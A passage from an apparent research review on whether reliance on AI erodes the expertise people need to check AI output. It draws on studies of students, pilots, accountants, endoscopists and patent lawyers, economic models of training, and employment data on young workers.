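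The two exceptions suggest that changing people's behaviour isn't always enough to improve learning. Students whose tutor guided them step by step gained no more knowledge than those who used ordinary ChatGPT. In another experiment, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results.

In most of the harmful designs, the AI did the task that people were later tested on. Liu and colleagues' assistant solved fractions for people who then had to solve fractions without it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the AI could write the essay, but the test required knowledge of gene editing, which explanations helped students learn. A law student might similarly lose little by having AI format citations, but a lot by having it decide which precedents apply.

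In a randomised trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, those who used AI early did better later when they no longer had it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers, Daniel Schwarcz. So it may matter less than people expect whether students try a task before they turn to AI, as in Kapur's experiment and as many teachers would want. But Midwest Frontier AI points out that the other group could use AI too, though only as a final editor. The trial therefore compared two ways of using AI, and didn't test whether students would learn more without it.

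Time pressure probably explains some of the remaining differences. Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to hurry, while Contractor and Reyes's students spent about the same time on the topic with or without AI. AI often makes homework quicker, and a student who stops when the answers are done gets less practice. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite, the loss in exam scores came mainly from the AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got the same scores. The students who took longer may have been more conscientious, but the result suggests that a workplace where people use AI to meet tighter deadlines will be a poor place to learn.

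*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that the same AI tool can replace practice or support it, and that the finished work doesn't show whether the learner practised. An employer therefore can't easily tell how a learner is using the tool. Two junior programmers might submit equally good code, even though only one of them could have found the bug in it.

### Are these the skills that checking needs?

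Losing a skill matters less for oversight if overseers don't use it. A programmer who reviews AI-written code may never need to remember how to start a Trio task, because an assistant or a web search can supply that. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz for this sort of reason, and tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. These skills are close to what Gugerty and Olson's expert debuggers were good at, so the lower scores are a cause for concern.

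The loss seems greatest where checking is hardest. A crash is easy to notice, but working out its cause takes the kind of understanding that the programmers without AI had gained from their own errors. People who had delegated all the work could perhaps still have read a short Trio program and said what it was meant to do, but they would have been less able to explain why it sometimes did something else.

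Still, a debugging quiz doesn't test oversight. It doesn't show how often someone would wrongly reject good code, so it can't give a sensitivity (d′). Its errors also weren't necessarily the kind that AI systems make. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposal for measuring how people learn to check AI, reviews several of these experiments and concludes that none can replace a delayed test of verification. In such a test, people who had learned with AI and people who had learned without it would tell right outputs from wrong ones some weeks later.

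The closest evidence so far comes from *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, some of whom were randomly given access to an AI drafting tool. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that the tool improved the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. At the end, lawyers from both groups reviewed a patent application without AI, a task that requires noticing omissions and claims that are too broad or too narrow.

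Lawyers with at least seven years' experience reviewed the application better if they had used AI during the three months. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, though Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that more of them scored high and more scored low. One interpretation is that people need a foundation of knowledge before they can learn from an AI system's drafts. A senior lawyer who sees an unusual claim can ask why the tool chose it, while a junior may not realise that it is unusual.

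The junior lawyers' result is much too uncertain to settle the matter. According to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 juniors did the review, and 7 of them had worked without AI. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly ±0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have improved by 0.45, as the senior lawyers did, or declined by as much. Google paid for the study, which tested a custom tool, and only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed all of it.

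The juniors in both groups had also trained and worked before the experiment began, so three months with a drafting tool could change only a small part of what they knew. A trainee endoscopist who has AI marks on the screen from the first day may have much less skill to rely on without them. The risk is probably greatest for people who learn a whole profession with AI from the start, and an experiment that lasts an hour or even three months can't measure it.

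## Whether trained experts lose skill

People who learned their profession before AI arrived have skills they could lose. Psychologists have studied skill loss for more than a century, but mostly in people who stopped doing a task altogether. Experts who use AI usually keep doing part of the task, so the older research is a better guide to which skills are easily lost than to how fast these experts would lose them.

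### How unused skills decay

In one of the earliest experiments on skill retention, the psychologist Edgar Swift learned to type by practising for 50 days, stopped for about two years, and then practised again for 11 days. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes this and similar experiments, in which people got worse after a break but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. An expert who is out of practice may therefore recover fairly quickly by practising again, but that doesn't help someone who has to take over from a machine at once.

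The best-known attempt to measure skill loss is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, who pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reports that people lost almost no skill after less than a day without practice, but lost 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more. A decline that large would take a typical person from the middle of the group at the end of training to about the 8th percentile of that group.

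People lost more skill on mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical ones (0.75). They also lost more accuracy (1.02) than speed (0.33). Both results are a concern for oversight, which is mostly mental work and depends on accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also found that skills decayed more after longer disuse and on tasks with greater cognitive demands.

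The 1998 figures for long gaps rest on very little evidence. About half of the results came from tests within a week, and only 2%, or about four results, from gaps of more than a year. Tatel collected 457 sources on skills that involve physical movement, including many medical ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of that analysis, estimates that people without practice lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months if the test measures accuracy, and about 13 months if it measures speed.

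Most people in these studies had only recently learned the task, so experts probably keep their skills for longer. The estimates also leave out purely mental skills, such as judging a contract. But they suggest that a certificate is poor evidence of current ability. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

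An expert can score lower on a second test without having lost skill. People can do most tasks faster if they accept more mistakes, so someone who hurries through the second test will be less accurate even if they could still do the task as well as before.

### Pilots who could fly but lost track

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly a simulator with various automatic systems turned off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a navigation computer.

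The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. On arrival at the airport, with no autopilot and no display showing them how to steer, they strayed from 10% of their assigned altitudes and 15% of their assigned speeds. With the autopilot on, they strayed from 2% and 8%, and the difference could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying without both the autopilot and the display.

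Navigation went much worse. Without the computer, the pilots had to follow a chart and radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misplaced the point where they should have broken off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The others had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

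Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. This part of the experiment most resembles oversight. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was in time. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, all but one pilot followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off four or more times.

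These results don't prove that the pilots had got worse, because nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft. They may never have been good at diagnosing rare failures. Pilots who said they practised such failures in training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that gives better evidence of loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures.

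Pilots may be able to practice with the automation on. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. With the navigation computer on, their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but the correlation may just reflect that some pilots are less attentive than others, whatever equipment they use.

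### Accountants without their software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that had relied on software for years to keep track of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its staff found that they no longer understood the task well enough to do it properly, although they had been responsible for the results all along.

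Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which staff lost skill. As they came to trust the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, let their own knowledge lapse and checked its output less carefully, which made them depend on it more. Managers didn't notice because the work kept getting done.

This is a single case, which the researchers reconstructed afterwards without test scores from before the software was installed. In a firm like this, some of what looks like forgetting may be due to staff turnover, since people who joined after the installation may never have learned the task. But the case shows how a firm can go for years without finding out that its overseers can't do the work they are approving.

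### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The most direct measurements of experts before and after they began using AI come from colonoscopy. The endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps (small growths on the bowel wall), while an AI system marks suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, or precancerous polyp.

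*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. They had about 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795 patients) with those done without AI in the three months after (648 patients).

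The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

Forgetting probably doesn't explain all of the decline in these endoscopists' detection rate, which fell by a fifth in about three months. They had decades of practice and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

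Another reason for doubt is that detection was also lower with the AI on (25.3%) than before the AI arrived (28.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. In the trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the endoscopists had only become worse at spotting polyps, the AI's marks on the screen should have brought detection back to 28.4% or higher. Perhaps the AI helped much less than in the trials, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Or the endoscopists may have got worse at something the AI can't correct, such as moving the camera slowly enough to show the whole bowel wall.

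The mix of patients probably changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

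The number of adenomas per patient fits this explanation slightly better than a loss of skill. If endoscopists were overlooking more adenomas, they should also have found fewer in patients who had several, but the average among patients with at least one adenoma was 1.9 in both periods. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error is wide enough to include a real decline.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises similar concerns about the patients. She adds that the study didn't record how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps, and that detection was low to begin with, compared with a US target of 35%.

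The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the pattern.

The study also led its researchers to question the trials in which AI had raised detection. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the senior author, Yuichi Mori, suggested that using AI might already have affected endoscopists in the comparison groups, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. If so, the gap between days with and without AI should have been especially large in Poland. It was only 2.9 points, although the sample was too small to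 rule out a larger effect.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to critics published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Sánchez similarly classes the result as a "signal", his label for single studies and designs open to confounding.

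### Thirteen endoscopists in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven were less experienced.

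The less experienced group found polyps in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after it was removed. The rise from the first phase to the last is weak evidence of learning, because three of the group, who had started with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. After adjusting for who did the examinations, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change between the two phases (odds ratio 1.03).

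The experienced group is the one to compare with the Polish endoscopists.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the second test took place | While AI was in use on other days | After AI had been removed |
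| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Detection with AI on | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Odds ratio, after compared with before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

These two results conflict less than they seem to, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The results' intervals overlap, and a true odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower the detection rate from 28% to about 24%, is compatible with both. If the true effect were the same in both countries, results at least this far apart would occur about 7% of the time.

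The studies also measured different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any loss was probably in detecting smaller or less dangerous ones. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so an endoscopist who had begun to overlook 3 mm adenomas would do worse only on the Polish measure. The Norwegian endoscopists also estimated the size of each polyp themselves, so a change in how they judged size could hide a change in detection or look like one.

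The studies also differ in the order of their phases. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, and may have fallen into the habit of waiting for it to mark something. The Norwegians had stopped using AI, and the experienced group's colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average about four months after those with AI, so any bad habits had time to fade. The Polish design is therefore closer to what happens when a hospital's system breaks down for a day, and the Norwegian design is a better test of lasting damage.

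The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. It included only six endoscopists, and their results varied widely, with three improving and three getting worse. It ran from 2021 to 2025 without a comparison group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill.

A Japanese study had a design closer to the Polish one but lasted much longer. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one hospital for three years, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates did well without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a steady loss of skill, but this study also lacked a group without access to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial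 on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed, although Okumura and colleagues matched them statistically. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, so such a large gap could also mean that more patients with cancer happened to be examined in the rooms without AI.

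### Ability, effort or criterion

Even if detection did fall in Poland, the endoscopists may have searched less carefully rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which describes a loss of effort more than a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, but it doesn't show that the effect continued after AI was switched off.

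Van de Sande and colleagues suggest another possibility, skill reallocation, in which endoscopists with a reliable AI system spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on showing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. That could be sensible as long as the AI is working. But the Polish study didn't measure where the endoscopists directed their attention, so it can't confirm that this happened.

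The endoscopists could also have changed their response criterion. After seeing the AI mark many harmless spots, they might have wanted stronger evidence before removing a tiny growth. They would then find fewer adenomas but also remove less harmless tissue. The adenoma detection rate reflects adenomas found (hits) but not harmless tissue removed (false alarms), so it can't distinguish a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity (d′).

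A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to start using AI now or a year later. Before AI, during its use and some weeks after its removal, both groups would watch the same recorded colonoscopies without AI and mark everything suspicious. Using the same recordings would rule out differences between patients, and including some without polyps would provide a false-alarm rate. Researchers could also tell the endoscopists before some of the sessions that their scores would count, to see whether extra effort made a difference. The explanations predict different results:

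| What changed | d′ without AI | False alarms | Effect of telling endoscopists that scores count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Lower | The same or more | Little improvement |
| Effort | Lower | Could go either way | d′ largely recovers |
| Response criterion | The same | Fewer | Little change in d′ |

Recordings don't test how well someone handles the camera, so the study would also need live procedures. In some of these, a second endoscopist could examine the patient straight afterwards to find what the first had missed. A simple comparison of detection rates would need about 1,900 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,900 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 24%. It would need more if some endoscopists were affected much more than others. Neither the Polish study nor the experienced group in Norway was that large.

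Endoscopists who have stopped looking carefully might improve as soon as their hospital reminds them that the AI is off, but those who have lost ability would need practice, possibly including regular sessions without AI.

### From spotting polyps to reasoning

Finding a polyp is more like reading a mammogram than like judging a contract or a proof. The older research suggests that reasoning could be at greater risk, because mental skills faded faster than physical ones and the pilots had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with steering. But none of that research involved modern AI, and Sánchez found no study that measured how well doctors diagnose patients without AI after a period of using it.

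In the experiment with patent lawyers, however, three months with AI seemed to improve the senior lawyers' unaided reviewing. They may have kept their skills because they still had to read and correct the drafts, whereas the accountants' software worked without anyone following the steps. If that explains the difference, the AI researchers who say they barely look at code are at greater risk of losing skill than the lawyers. This explanation is a guess based on very different cases, and three months is too short to rule out a slower decline among the lawyers.

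Surveys in which clinicians say they fear losing their skills add little to the evidence, because the fear came before it. Europe's main society for gastrointestinal endoscopy warned of deskilling in 2019, but Budzyń and colleagues found no original research on it in colonoscopy when they searched for studies up to November 2024. A survey taken now may partly measure how many clinicians have heard about the Polish study.

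Clinicians' views of their own ability are somewhat more relevant, but confidence isn't the same as performance. Tatel cites a study of military doctors returning from deployment, who felt less confident about procedures they had rarely done while away (a correlation of 0.64 between exposure and confidence). Those doctors knew which procedures they had missed. A clinician who uses AI every day still does the job and sees good results, and may not realise which parts of the job they no longer practise. Clinicians who have lost skill could therefore be among the least worried.

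## The future supply of experts

A field can lose expertise even if no expert forgets anything. Experts retire, and if too few people have trained to replace them, fewer people will be able to check the field's work.

### A shortage that takes eight years to appear

Suppose a field has 10,000 experts. Each year 400 of them (4%) retire or leave, and 400 people who have just finished eight years of training replace them. Then employers find that AI can do most of the trainees' work, and they cut the number of new trainees from 400 a year to 200.

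For eight years the number of experts stays the same, because everyone who qualifies in that time had already started training. After that only 200 qualify each year, and the number of experts t years later is

5,000 + 5,000 × 0.96^t

| Years since intake halved | All experts | Under ten years' experience | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,000 | about 3,350 | about 6,650 |
| 18 | about 8,300 | about 1,700 | about 6,650 |
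| 25 | about 7,500 | about 1,700 | about 5,800 |
| Long run | 5,000 | about 1,700 | about 3,300 |

The number settles at 5,000 because 4% of 5,000 is 200, which makes departures equal arrivals. In year 18, all the missing experts are junior. The field has as many people with ten years' experience as it ever had, and its average expert is more experienced than before. A hospital or law firm that relies on senior staff to check AI outputs might not notice a problem for nearly two decades.

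A fall in the number of experts is slow to reverse. If employers restore the old intake in year 8, when the first small group qualifies, seven more small groups are already in training, so the number of experts still falls to about 8,600 before it starts to recover. If they wait until year 18, it falls to about 7,400. An employer who responds only when experts become hard to hire will therefore be at least eight years late. The number of trainees gives a much earlier warning because it starts falling in the first year.

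Real fields can soften a shortage by recruiting from abroad or persuading people to retire later. If only 3% left each year, 200 entrants would sustain about 6,700 experts. The field might also need fewer experts than it used to. But the example assumes that employers halve their intake, and economists have asked whether AI would make them do so.

### Paying for training with routine work

An employer who pays to train someone can lose that person to a rival. The economist Gary Becker saw this as the basic difficulty with training in general skills, which are useful to many employers. In many professions, beginners compensate their employer by doing routine work while they learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer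 in return for training.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain between a senior and a beginner. The beginner has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The senior therefore passes on knowledge gradually and takes the beginner's work as payment. AI does the simplest work almost for free, so a beginner is useful only after learning enough to outperform it. AI may also make fully trained people more productive.

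The result depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. If it is below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

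The number e comes from Garicano and Rayo's earlier work on apprenticeships without AI. *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017) found that a firm makes the most profit by giving a novice enough free knowledge at the start to produce 1/e of a trained person's output, and making the novice earn the remaining knowledge.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a trained person produces Y a year, and the firm starts by teaching the novice enough to produce y. The novice works without pay but can leave at any time and earn the value of what they produce. To make staying just worthwhile, the firm has to raise the novice's output each year by the interest rate r. Training then lasts ln(Y/y)/r years, and in today's money the firm earns

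profit = y × ln(Y/y)/r

The more knowledge a firm gives a novice at the start, the more the novice produces, but the less is left to teach and the shorter the apprenticeship. Profit is highest when the novice's initial output, y, is Y/e, or about 37% of a trained person's output, Y. Training then lasts 1/r years, where r is the interest rate, so at a rate of 10% it lasts ten years.

AI sets a minimum for y, because a novice who can't outperform AI earns the firm nothing. If the minimum is below Y/e, the firm can continue as before. If it is higher, the firm has to give away more than it wants to. The table shows the results of the simplified version if a trained person's output stays the same.

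| Expertise leverage ratio | Length of training | Firm's profit, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | 73% |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | 41% |

So training can still be profitable when the ratio is slightly below e. It becomes unprofitable only when the firm's earnings from it no longer cover its other costs, such as the time seniors spend teaching.

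Better AI can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose a trained lawyer produces 100 units of work and AI comes to match a novice who produces 60. The trained lawyer then produces about 1.7 times as much as the AI, and the firm has less reason to train anyone. If the same AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to 180, the ratio is 3 and the firm would keep training novices. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

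The threat depends on beginners having no way to pay for their training except through routine work. If they could borrow, or bind themselves to work for low pay after qualifying, firms wouldn't need that work in return for training them. The exchange also matters less where a government or university pays for most of the training. The model probably fits law and consulting firms better than mathematics.

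### Who learns from whom

Beginners can also keep their jobs but learn less. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models the spread of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words and pass on mainly by working together. In the model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts take on several novices each, and the weakest take on none, so the best experts' skills spread.

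Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert who runs a project needs five novices. The 20 best experts train all the novices. Then a machine takes over part of the routine work, so each project needs only four novices. The 20 best experts now train 80 novices, and the other 20 go to the next five experts, who weren't good enough to hire anyone before. All 100 novices still have jobs, and output rises because more projects are running. But a fifth of the next generation learn from weaker experts and will be weaker teachers themselves.

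Over many generations this slows growth. In the simplest case, where expert skill follows a Pareto distribution (a few people are far better than the rest), skill rises each generation by a factor of n^(1/k), where n is the number of novices each active expert trains and k is larger when exceptional experts are rarer. If k is 3, cutting n from 5 to 4 reduces the improvement per generation from 71% to 59%.

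Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, since they would earn more later. But they have no savings, can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, and can't accept wages below zero. The best experts therefore have no reason to consider novices' future earnings when deciding how many to take. Ide finds that automation can therefore make current and future generations worse off in total, even though it raises output at first.

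AI could have the opposite effect if it also saves experts' time. If each of the best experts could run 50% more projects, with four novices on each instead of five, they would train six novices for every five they train now, and the best skills would spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but describes that evidence as preliminary. Anecdotal reports suggest that some graduates may be joining smaller, mid-tier firms, but nobody has yet tracked where the people who lost out went.

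The strongest assumption is that novices learn exactly what their mentor knows. Real trainees also learn from other people, books and their own mistakes. If mentors matter less than the model assumes, moving trainees between them does less harm. The baseline model also treats every routine task as equally good for learning, so automating citation formatting harms learning as much as automating legal research, though Ide relaxes this in an extension. Still, the model gives a reason to look beyond the number of entry-level jobs, because a count of trainees, the early warning in the stock example, would not reveal this problem.

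### When good advice discourages learning

The third model has no apprentices or employers. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms, and that the second is useless without the first.

People gain general knowledge and knowledge about their own problem through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and also learns something that would help others. The programmer mostly cares about the fix, so the benefit to others doesn't affect how hard they try. If AI supplies the fix, the programmer has less reason to investigate, and other people miss the general lesson.

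Meanwhile the world changes, so old general knowledge becomes less useful. If X is the stock of shared knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the general facts, then in the next period

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

where E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes. In the basic model, AI gives advice only about particular cases. It adds nothing to X directly, and reduces it by lowering E.

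In this model, shared knowledge can disappear if people respond strongly enough to incentives. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. Knowledge can disappear when the elasticity is above 4. When shared knowledge is already low, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. It also reduces the reward for effort by about 29%, because knowing the particular case helps less when people know less in general. With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the knowledge that remains. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling.

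Below 4, more accurate advice reduces shared knowledge but doesn't create a trap. Above 4, as long as the advice stays below a threshold of accuracy, a society keeps its shared knowledge only if it starts with enough. Past that threshold, every society ends up with none, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. People may then get excellent advice about their own cases but lack the general knowledge needed to use it.

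An elasticity of 4 is very high. At that level, people cut their effort by about a third when the reward falls by 10%. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate the actual elasticity. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be lower in fields like medicine, where licensing rules require a minimum amount of training. They cite research finding that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to AI. That decline fits the mechanism, but it isn't evidence of a collapse.

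The proposed remedy is to limit the accuracy of personal advice by adding noise to it. Some accuracy helps people, but beyond a certain point the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. If shared knowledge is already too low, a regulator would first withhold all personal advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then allow advice up to the best level of accuracy.

Setting such a limit on accuracy safely would be hard, even if the model were right. When knowledge spreads through a very large community, the best accuracy is close to the point of collapse. With an elasticity of 5, it approaches 83% of the threshold, so a regulator who set the limit about 20% too high could cause a collapse. The calculation also uses average welfare over an unlimited future, so it ignores temporary losses, such as the harm to patients who receive worse advice while society rebuilds its knowledge.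 By contrast, better ways of sharing what people learn always make people better off in the model and make collapse less likely.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider an extension in which AI also produces general knowledge, from what they call synthetic data. The worst outcome is then a low level of knowledge instead of none, because some arrives even if people make no effort. More accurate personal advice still reduces effort and leaves society with less knowledge than it would otherwise have. They think this extension applies best where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs.

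In mathematics, AI systems now produce far more new results than they did when Acemoglu and colleagues wrote the paper, so the basic model's assumption that all new knowledge comes from people no longer holds there. It is less clear whether a proof that nobody understands adds to shared knowledge in their sense.

### Expertise without oversight

None of the three models measures the ability to oversee AI. Garicano and Rayo measure what a trained person produces, and Ide measures how productive an expert is. Someone can be very productive with AI and still be poor at finding its errors, like the radiologists who found more cancers overall with AI's help but fewer of the ones it missed.

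Acemoglu and colleagues come closer, because people in their model have to combine the machine's advice with their own judgement. But these people know exactly how accurate the advice is and give it the right weight, so they have no automation bias. The advice also never has systematic errors that someone would need to catch. An economy in the model with the best possible level of advice could still have no protection against a faulty software update.

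A model of oversight would have to include the overseers' hit rate. If AI systems produce N outputs and a share p are wrong, and overseers check a share c of them and catch a share h of the errors they check, then

errors that get through = N × p × (1 − c × h)

Fewer experts would mostly reduce coverage (c), and worse training would reduce the hit rate (h). With 1,000 errors, full coverage and a hit rate of 80%, 200 errors get through. If the number of experts halves and each checks as much as before, 600 get through. If all the experts stay but their hit rate falls to 40%, 600 also get through. The three models help explain why either might happen, but they can't predict how large the effect would be.

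### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment had fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment among experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Their update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), uses data to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll.

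Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as it did in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. The study's original headline figure was 13%, but it came from a different method, so comparing it with the 19% overstates how much the gap has grown.

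Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for these jobs, not dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mainly use it to support their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners' routine work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and some of their results give reason for doubt. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else could have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The adjustment could also be removing part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

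The gap is much smaller in a large national survey, too. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by about 2 points in the survey, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The survey gap could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the discrepancy between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The payroll figures may therefore be a poor guide to the future supply of doctors.

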